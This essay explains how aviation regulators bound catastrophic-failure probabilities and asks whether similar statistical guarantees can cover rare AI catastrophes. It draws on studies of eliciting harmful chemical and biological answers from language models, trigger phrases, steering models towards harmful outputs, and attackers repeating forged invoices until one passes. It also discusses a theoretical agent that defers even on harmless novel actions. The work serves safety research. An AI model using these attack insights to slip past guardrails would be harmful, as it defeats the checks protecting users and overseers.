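The figure therefore depends on a rough estimate and an assumed count. If an aircraft had 1,000 catastrophic conditions, all at the limit, the total would be one accident per million hours, ten times the original goal. Regulators apply the figure well beyond Concorde. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, EASA plans to use it for electric air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas. These aircraft may have a very different number of catastrophic conditions.

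Even with 100 conditions, a large fleet could have several accidents while meeting every limit. Suppose 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 60,000 hours. A single condition at the limit would have about a 6% chance of occurring during those 60 million hours, but 100 such conditions would cause six accidents on average. This is a worst case, because most conditions should be well below the limit. The FAA says the values are neither goals nor expectations for the accident rate, and that it has kept them because safety in service has been acceptable.

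### Averages that can't hide a dangerous phase

The limits are still averages. The FAA defines the average probability per flight hour as the predicted number of occurrences over the life of all aircraft of a type, divided by their total flight hours. By the α/π limit, if every occurrence of a catastrophic condition fell in the 1% of flight hours flown from very dusty airports, the rate there could be 100 times the allowed average.

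But the FAA blocks some obvious ways to make a risk look smaller. Suppose a failure is catastrophic only during landing and has a probability of five in a billion per landing. Averaged over a ten-hour flight, that is half of one in a billion per hour, which would meet the target of one in a billion. The FAA instead tells manufacturers to divide the probability per flight by one hour, however long the flight is, which gives five in a billion per hour and misses the target.

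The FAA treats weather similarly. It says manufacturers should usually assign a probability of 1 to conditions the aircraft is designed to handle, including landings in very poor visibility. Under that rule, if an automatic landing system would cause a crash only in dense fog, the manufacturer can't multiply its failure rate by the small share of landings made in fog, and the system has to be safe enough for a landing in those conditions.

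When manufacturers calculate the risk of a protection system failing when it is needed, they may multiply the probability that the system fails by the probability of some rare events it guards against. For a fire in a cargo compartment, the FAA accepts a probability of 3.5 in 100 million per flight hour. If an uncontrolled fire is catastrophic, a fire-protection system that was out of action about 3% of the time would, by this calculation, meet the one-in-a-billion limit. To prevent this, the FAA says that any single failure that disables such a system should also meet the criteria for major failure conditions.

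### Two channels and one shared fault

No test can directly measure a failure rate of one in a billion per hour, because by the binomial bound it would need about three billion failure-free hours. Manufacturers instead combine parts whose failure rates they can measure. They do this using a fault tree, which starts from the condition to be avoided and works down to the failures that could cause it.

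Suppose an aircraft has two flight-control computers, each fails about once per 100,000 hours, and losing both is catastrophic. An average flight lasts two hours, and both computers are working at take-off. If they fail independently, the calculation is:

- Probability that one given computer fails during the flight: 2 × 10⁻⁵.
- Probability that both fail: (2 × 10⁻⁵)² = 4 × 10⁻¹⁰.
- Average per flight hour: 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, a fifth of the limit.

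Now suppose both computers get their power through the same connector, which fails once per 10 million hours. The tree needs a second branch, because the condition now occurs if both computers fail separately or if the connector fails. The second branch contributes 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is 500 times the first and 100 times the limit. Adding a third computer on the same connector would barely reduce the total.

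The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent, so a small amount of dependence can ruin it. In this example, if just one computer failure in 100 had a cause that also disabled the other computer, the result would again be about 10⁻⁷ per hour. The FAA lists leaking fluids, local fires, shared sensors and mistakes in design or maintenance among the possible common causes. Manufacturers look for them in three ways:

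- A zonal analysis examines equipment installed close together.
- A particular risk analysis examines outside events, such as a bird strike or a burst tyre.
- A common mode analysis looks for shared errors in specification, manufacture or maintenance.

A shared connector would also break a separate rule that no single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely. Engineers have to assume that any one part can fail on any flight. The FAA counts a set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. The rule excepts failures that any knowledgeable, experienced person would agree won't happen, but manufacturers can't use a probability calculation to claim this exception.

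This rule protects against errors in the estimates. If a manufacturer underestimates a part's failure rate by a factor of 1,000, the aircraft can still survive that part's failure. The rule also requires someone to examine the design for shared weaknesses, even when the calculated probability of failure looks very low.

Hidden failures can also remove the benefit of redundancy. If the backup computer fails unnoticed, the aircraft may fly for months with only one working computer. When two failures are enough to cause a catastrophe and one of them could stay hidden for more than one flight, the FAA limits the probability of the hidden failures to one in 1,000. It also limits the risk that remains once a hidden failure has occurred. In the FAA's worked example, seven combinations of failures have a total probability of about 0.9 in a billion per flight hour, which is within the overall limit.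 Three of the seven still exceed these extra limits. One of the three includes a part that has a four in 1,000 probability of being broken without anyone knowing.

### Why software has no failure rate

A connector can wear out or break, but a mistake in software is there from the day it is installed. The mistake causes trouble whenever the program receives inputs that trigger it, and two computers running the same program will both have it, so the calculation for independent failures doesn't apply. The FAA calls such mistakes errors and distinguishes them from failures, although an error can cause a failure.

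Engineers can test a simple system in every possible state, but a complex one has too many, so the FAA lets manufacturers use development assurance, a planned set of checks meant to find and correct mistakes in the requirements, the design and the finished product. The checks are more rigorous when a failure could have worse effects. For software, the FAA recognises DO-178, a standard from the US body RTCA. Its current edition, DO-178C, has five levels.

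| Level | Worst effect of an error | How thoroughly tests must exercise the program |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself |
| B | Hazardous | Produce every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major | Run every statement |
| D | Minor | No requirement of this kind |
| E | None | No requirement |

Suppose a program opens a valve if the pressure is high and the aircraft is on the ground. At level C, one test that runs the line opening the valve would be enough to cover that line. At level A, testers would also have to show that changing only the pressure, or only the aircraft's position, changes what the program does. The standard has many other objectives, including reviews and a record linking each piece of code to a requirement.

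A software level describes the work done on a program, and nobody can convert it to a failure probability. Level A software may be extremely reliable, but the evidence for this is indirect. The checks are best at finding where the program departs from its requirements. The FAA also asks manufacturers to validate the requirements, which depends much more on judgment.

### Pilot response and the Boeing 737 MAX

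The FAA doesn't consider it feasible to assign a probability to pilot error either. If a warning is recognisable and the necessary response doesn't overload the crew, the manufacturer may assume that the crew will respond correctly. The act-or-ask rule relies on a similar assumption when it counts every deferral as harmless, but aircraft manufacturers are supposed to check their assumptions with pilots and human-factors specialists, and in simulators if necessary.

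Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes show how much can depend on how failure targets are set. The aircraft crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a sensor gave a false reading of the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and a flight-control function called MCAS responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down. Each aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

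In its September 2019 recommendations, the US National Transportation Safety Board said Boeing had classified unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major" because it assumed pilots would recognise the problem and counteract it. Boeing tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, the tail surface that MCAS controls, but did not simulate the sensor fault that might cause the movement. In the accidents, the same fault also triggered a stall warning and alerts about airspeed and altitude, so the crews had to deal with several alarms at once.

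Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond to the fault within about four seconds. But according to the 2020 final report of the US House transportation committee, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to it in a simulator in 2012 and considered the result catastrophic.

The severity classification mattered more than any failure rate. The limit for a major condition is 10,000 times looser than for a catastrophic one, and the ban on single failures doesn't apply to major conditions. If Boeing had classified the condition as catastrophic, it could not have relied on one sensor. The engineers identified the right hazard but misjudged its severity, and an accurate failure rate for the sensor would not have revealed that mistake.

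The FAA says its 2024 circular carries out an instruction in a 2020 act of Congress to emphasise clear documentation of failure modes and pilot response times. Under the circular, manufacturers should consider what happens if the crew responds late or not at all, and shouldn't use pilot action as a substitute for sound design. They can still assume the crew will respond correctly if they have checked that this is reasonable to expect. The weak point remains, because the check covers only the situations the manufacturer thinks to simulate.

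### Rules for machine-learned components

DO-178 is poorly suited to neural networks, even though they are software. Engineers can link each line of an ordinary program to a requirement, but not each of the millions of numbers in a trained network. A test that runs every line of the network's code would show almost nothing about whether the network recognises a runway.

EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, partly in response to the EU's AI Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal covers systems that learn from data at two levels of automation. At Level 1 the system assists a person, and at Level 2 it works together with one. Neither level covers systems that act without human oversight. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework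 to the rules for each area of aviation.

In a 2026 discussion paper, EASA says manufacturers need evidence that an AI system performs its function safely within its "declared operational domain", and that this evidence must be clearly linked to the aviation safety assessment. For a runway-detection camera, the domain might be daylight landings on paved runways. The evidence includes robustness tests, monitoring in service and controls on how the manufacturer selects and labels data.

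A manufacturer could provide part of this evidence with a marginal guarantee on how often the camera misses a runway in the declared domain, or with group-conditional guarantees for rain and haze separately. But even a miss rate of one in 10,000 landings would be far above the limit for catastrophic failures, so the rest of the aircraft would have to make a miss survivable, for example with a radio landing aid that doesn't depend on the camera.

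The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance distinguishes systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that continue to learn, and favours starting with lower-risk uses. SAE and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, have a joint committee on a development standard for machine-learned components, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. The emphasis on process and a limited domain follows the existing approach to ordinary software.

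### What an open-ended AI system lacks

A firm could apply much of this to the payment assistant. It could list the ways a payment can go wrong, such as the wrong supplier, the wrong amount or a duplicate, and limit how often each may happen based on the harm it causes. It could also add a second check on large payments, so that a single mistake by the assistant isn't enough to send one.

The second check has to be independent of the first. Suppose the assistant would get 20 of 1,000 large payments wrong, and another model reviews each one. If the reviewer missed one error in 20 at random, about one wrong payment would get through. But if five of the 20 errors came from forged invoices that neither model can detect, about six would get through. Two language models trained on similar text may well share such weaknesses. A phone call to the supplier, using a number already on file, would be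 much more independent than a second reading of the same invoice.

Listing failure conditions gets harder as a system becomes more general. The FAA gives the example of a system that predicts windshear, a sudden change in wind. Its software may be complex, but its only failures are false alerts, misleading information and losing the ability to predict. The list would be much longer for an assistant that writes code, answers medical questions and sends emails. One wrong sentence could be harmless or fatal depending on who reads it, so the designers can't classify the failure without knowing the circumstances.

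Manufacturers can also draw on years of service records for similar parts in similar conditions. A newly trained model has no such record, and its predecessor's may not apply. When a manufacturer modifies a certified aircraft, it has to assess how the change affects the original safety case. Retraining a model can change its behaviour on any input, so developers can't easily confine that assessment to one part of the system.

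The aviation calculations also assume that nobody is trying to cause the failure. The FAA excludes sabotage and similar intentional acts from the external events in its safety assessment. But a fraudster can keep sending forged invoices until one gets past both the assistant and the check, so the probability that both will miss a randomly chosen error is a poor measure of the risk.

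## Can any statistical guarantee reach catastrophes never yet observed?

A statistical guarantee can cover a catastrophe that has never happened only if the designer adds assumptions that the data can't confirm. Without them, the best possible evidence is a record with no failures. By the binomial bound, showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion hours takes about three billion failure-free hours, or 342,000 years for a single copy. Even if the fleet of 1,000 aircraft in the aviation example flew all of its 60 million hours without a failure, that would only show a failure rate below about one in 20 million hours.

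Testing the payment assistant against a target of one catastrophe in a billion requests would require checking three billion requests, 30,000 times as many as it will serve.

### How far testing can go

Computer scientists studied this problem in the early 1990s, partly because of the one-in-a-billion targets for aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Testers would wait an average of 1.1 million years to see a failure if they ran one copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

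Fixing bugs during testing doesn't shorten the wait enough. Reliability growth models use past failures to predict how reliable a program will be after the latest fix. Butler and Finelli fitted one to a program whose failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

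Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, found similarly diminishing returns in a command and control system. Nearly 12 times as much testing increased the expected time to the next failure less than fourfold. Testing first finds the faults that cause frequent failures and leaves the rare ones. In data they cite on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

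Testing can show that a system meets an extreme reliability target if the system acts rarely and testers can run it much faster than real time. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system that handles one input a month would need only 16 days of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. Developers can similarly run an AI model on millions of simulated requests. But they also have to check whether each output was right, which Butler and Finelli note often takes longer than running the program. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that cheaper computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, so doubts about the test set-up and the program that judges the results had become more important.

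Later work hasn't removed the basic limit. In *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, Bishop accepts that testing can't give a low enough bound for critical software such as avionics. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for the most critical software, but recognises that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

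### What the prior has to supply

A Bayesian can combine testing with other evidence by building that evidence into the prior. Littlewood and Strigini first consider a designer who treats every failure rate as equally plausible. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance that the system will run for another t hours without one is

t₀/(t₀ + t).

After 1,000 clean hours, there is an even chance of another 1,000, but only a 0.1% chance of another million.

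They then ask how confident a designer must be before testing to conclude, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that the system has an even chance of lasting a million hours. In one of their examples, the designer must already put that chance at 46%, so the test raises it by only four percentage points.

The table shows why. It gives the chance that a system with a given true catastrophe rate would handle a million requests without a catastrophe.

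| True rate | Chance of a million clean requests |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.005% |
| 1 in a million | 37% |
| 1 in 10 million | 90% |
| 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

A clean record is strong evidence against the first rate but does little to distinguish the last two. If the target is one in a billion, the test can't exclude rates that are too low for it to detect but still too high to accept, so confidence that the true rate is lower has to come from the prior.

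Designers often look to the development process for that confidence. Suppose a firm used the same methods for n earlier products and all of them met the target. If nothing was known beforehand about how reliable the methods are, the expected chance that the next product will meet the target is (n+1)/(n+2), or about 92% after ten successes. A million requests without a failure raise this only to 92.4% if a product that misses the target would fail once in 10 million requests, but to above 99.999% if it would fail once in 100,000. The conclusion therefore depends mostly on which failure rates the designer considered plausible for a product that misses the target.

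Even the 92% is optimistic, because it assumes that the firm knows all ten products really met the target and that the new product resembles them. Testing couldn't have shown the first of these either. On the second, Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are. There is no convincing measure for two language models trained on different data either.

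In 2011 they gave more weight to the probability that a program contains no relevant fault. If a designer is justifiably 99% sure of this, the chance that the program ever fails is at most 1%, however long it runs. By comparison, a system that fails once in a billion hours has about a 6% chance of failing during the fleet's 60 million hours. Proofs and careful reviews can support the claim that a short program has no relevant fault, such as one that rejects payments above a fixed amount, but the claim isn't credible for an assistant that already gets 2% of its requests wrong.

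### Forecasting from milder cases

Another approach is to extrapolate from near misses. Engineers can do this for a bridge because a strong wind loads it in much the same way as a slightly weaker one. Littlewood and Strigini warn that software usually has no comparable measure of stress, and that particular combinations of events cause its failures.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, nevertheless found a regular pattern in the risk of harmful answers. A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so they measured each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the answer shows a given behaviour. A query may have a probability of one in a million, which reveals more than the fact that it produced no harmful answer when tried once. The forecast works as follows:

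1. Estimate the elicitation probability p for each query in a test set.
2. Convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the much smaller shares that matter in a large deployment.

The line implies that each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks −ln p for the worst query by the same factor. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent, which is proportional to −ln p, has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. Two more tenfold increases would each shrink it by another third, to about 1.8, so the worst query in 100,000 would have a probability of about 1.7%.

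In the main test, the researchers generated queries asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which they could compute without repeated sampling. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across their tests of this kind, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a standard curve to all the scores.

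The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, although the researchers report that 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Forecasts for power-seeking and other misaligned choices were more accurate, but those tests used artificial multiple-choice questions.

The deployments in these tests were at most 1,000 times larger than the test sets. Jones and colleagues think the forecasts could extend to billions of queries, but didn't test this. They also assume that test queries and future queries come from the same distribution.

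The method can only predict a catastrophe whose probability rises gradually across requests. Suppose one request in 100,000 contains a phrase that always triggers the harmful behaviour, which is otherwise extremely unlikely. A test set of 1,000 requests has a 99% chance of containing no such request, in which case its ten highest scores would give no sign that one existed.

### Estimating the probability of one rare output

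A designer who can run the model freely and has specified the distribution of inputs can try to estimate the probability of a failure without waiting for one to occur at random. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested ways to estimate how often small language models would output a particular next token (a word or piece of a word). They first ran the models on about 4.3 billion random inputs from each of eight artificial distributions to find the true frequencies. They then selected tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and limited each method to 65,536 runs.

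Two of their methods use importance sampling, which draws dangerous inputs more often than they occur in use and then corrects for the difference. Suppose a phrase appears in one in a million requests, and the designer puts it in half of the test requests. Each failure on a request with the phrase then counts as 1/500,000 of a failure. If the model fails on 50 of 1,000 test requests, all containing the phrase, the estimated overall failure rate is one in 10 million. Ordinary sampling would probably need millions of requests to find one failure. But if the search misses another dangerous phrase, the failures it causes contribute nothing to the estimate.

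The other two methods extrapolate from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, so they don't need an input that produces the rare output. The better one, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), records activations on ordinary inputs, splits each input's activations into two uncorrelated parts, and combines parts from different inputs. With 65,536 inputs, this gives about 4.3 billion combinations. Like the calculation for two flight computers, QLD assumes independence, and its estimate can be wrong because uncorrelated parts may still depend on each other.

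Importance sampling did best in Wu and Hilton's tests, followed by the extrapolation method QLD, while the other extrapolation method barely beat a constant guess. Wu and Hilton still see promise in extrapolation because it may be possible to estimate an output's probability without finding an input that produces it. For example, we can estimate the probability of a chosen output of SHA-256, a standard hash function, by treating the function as random, even though finding an input that gives that output is infeasible.

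In a 2026 follow-up, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu point out that Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a designer wouldn't know. Without that adjustment, importance sampling often gave an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest tokens. QLD avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, most of all for the rarest tokens.

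Parulekar and Liu propose a method that estimates the probability of a rare output token in stages. It starts from typical activations and keeps those that come closest to producing the token. It then makes varied copies of these and repeats the selection with a stricter requirement. The estimate is the product of the shares that pass each stage, so thirty stages that each keep half would give about one in a billion. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the method did best on two of the three models and tied with QLD on the third. When underestimates counted much more heavily, QLD did better because it tended to overestimate.

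The new method relies on a probability distribution fitted to the activations. Parulekar and Liu attribute some severe underestimates, especially for strings of hexadecimal characters, to a poor fit in the tails. The reference values for the rarest tokens are also uncertain, because an event with a probability of one in a billion occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

Both studies used models with at most four layers and outputs of a single token. Wu and Hilton note that a designer could filter out a single worrying token, whereas the behaviours that matter probably involve many steps. Parulekar and Liu describe 2026 work by Angell and colleagues, who estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed request. They steer a copy of the model towards harmful answers and reweight the results. This method covers whole answers, but only for requests that somebody has thought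 of.

### An agent that defers on anything unprecedented

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) gives a different kind of guarantee, which limits what an agent will do that has never been done before. Its idealised agent has a set of world models, each of which predicts what will happen and how much reward will follow. The agent takes the most plausible models until their combined probability reaches a chosen share, then picks the plan with the best worst-case result across those models. At any step it can instead defer to a mentor, such as a human.

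The theorem says that if the agent is pessimistic enough, the probability that the agent itself causes an event of a kind that has never happened before is at most δ. The designers don't have to list the events they fear, but the proof needs a sufficiently rich set of models. For an event such as deleting the customer database, the set must include a model that matches experience so far but predicts that reward will vanish once the event happens. No data can refute that model until the event happens, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps considering it and avoids the deletion.

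The agent is just as cautious about harmless novelties. The first payment to a new supplier is also unprecedented, so the agent may leave it to the mentor. An event that only complicated models describe may start with a very low probability. Guarding against it then requires more pessimism, which makes the agent more cautious about everything else. The bound also doesn't cover harms with a precedent. If the mentor once paid a forged invoice, the theorem doesn't rule out the agent paying another.

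Cohen and Hutter also show that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, while its probability of deferring falls towards zero. That result requires the true world to be among the agent's models. It also concerns only the long run, so an organisation may still need to have a mentor available often in the first year.

### A bound from the most alarming plausible theory

Bengio and colleagues give a bound on harm in each particular context in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). Their system starts with many theories of how the world works, gives each a prior weight, and updates the weights as data arrive. Let P(i*) be the prior weight of the true theory. With probability at least 1−δ, at every time and in every context x,

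P(harm | true theory, x) ≤ the maximum over theories i of P(i | data) × P(harm | theory i, x) / (δ × P(i*)).

The proof limits how far the true theory's weight can fall. When the true theory generates the data, the inverse of its weight doesn't rise on average. By an extension of Markov's inequality to whole sequences, the chance that this inverse ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. So with probability at least 1−δ, the true theory's weight never falls below δ × P(i*), and its term in the maximum is then at least the true probability of harm.

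The bound can apply to a catastrophe nobody has seen, because some theories predict one, but it is loose. If the true theory has a prior weight of one in a million and δ is 5%, a true harm probability of one in a billion gives a bound of 2%, even after the true theory is clear from the data.

A second version is tighter. The system keeps every theory whose current weight is at least some cut-off below δ × P(i*), here one in 20 million, and the bound is the highest probability of harm that any of them predicts. If they all predict one in a billion or less, the bound is also that low. But if one of them predicts certain disaster, the bound is 100% and a guardrail based on it would block the action. A theory that agrees with the true one about everything observed so far never loses weight relative to it, so the guardrail could block the action indefinitely.

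The impossibility theorem doesn't rule out either approach, because it concerns distribution-free guarantees and both approaches depend on a prior. The proof places a tiny anomaly at an arbitrary input. A Bayesian system can't give significant weight to every possible anomaly, because the weights add up to 1 and at most 20 million theories can each have a weight of one in 20 million. It can act only because its prior gives most anomalies very little weight. If one of those anomalies is real, the true theory's prior weight, P(i*), is much smaller than the designer assumed, or zero, and the bound no longer holds. Data can't verify P(i*), so the designer has to defend it by argument, like the prior in a reliability claim.

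Finding the alarming theories is also difficult. A computer can check each of a handful of theories, but it has to search a rich set, and if it overlooks the one theory that predicts a disaster, the reported bound will be too low.

### When an adversary chooses the input

An average over inputs is useful only if inputs arrive in roughly the expected proportions, but a fraudster looks for inputs that fool the assistant. If the assistant always pays invoices with a certain layout, it will fail every time the fraudster sends one, even if that layout used to appear in only one request in a billion.

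Limiting the adversary would preserve part of the guarantee. If nobody can make any input more than K times as common as it was in calibration, an error rate of at most α becomes at most Kα. For example, if α is one in a billion and K is a million, the error rate is still at most one in 1,000. But K is enormous for an attacker who can write any request, so the bound is vacuous.

Even a fixed list of attacks becomes more dangerous when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a one in 10,000 chance of success, 10,000 independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success. Limiting each person to ten attempts would reduce that chance to 0.1%, provided the attacker can't return under other names. Jones and colleagues found that total risk can be high even when no single query is likely to work. Their forecasts cover attackers who draw from a fixed distribution, and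 they acknowledge that real attackers may adapt.

Developers also search for dangerous inputs and train the model on those they find. This removes known weaknesses, but Wu and Hilton note that protection against one search method generally transfers poorly to others. A search that finds nothing shows only that one method failed with the resources it had. The online method for tail risk described earlier allows for an adversary, but it adjusts only after a loss, which is too late to prevent the first catastrophe.

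### Safety cases for severe outcomes

A statistical bound can still be part of a broader argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, but the paper describes the debate about them for the most capable AI systems as being in its early stages.

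The weakest assumption in such a case can matter more than the bound. Suppose a developer calculates a catastrophe rate of one in a billion requests but sees a 1% chance that an assumption behind that figure is false. If the rate would then be one in 10,000, the overall probability of catastrophe is about one in a million per request, 1,000 times the calculated figure. Further testing under the same assumption wouldn't change the overall probability much. In their 2011 paper, Littlewood and Strigini say they would now put more emphasis on stating the confidence in a claim along with the claim.

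Their 1993 paper suggests designing the surroundings so that the software doesn't have to be ultra-reliable. Under British guidelines for nuclear plants at the time, safety-critical software was never assumed to have a failure probability below one in 10,000 per demand, so plants also had to rely on separate safety mechanisms. For the payment assistant, the bank's cap on the size of a transfer could be one such mechanism. Engineers can check a cap far more thoroughly than they can check the assistant, and it works just as well against a fraudster. The cap doesn't limit the number of payments, so the bank would also need a limit on the daily total.
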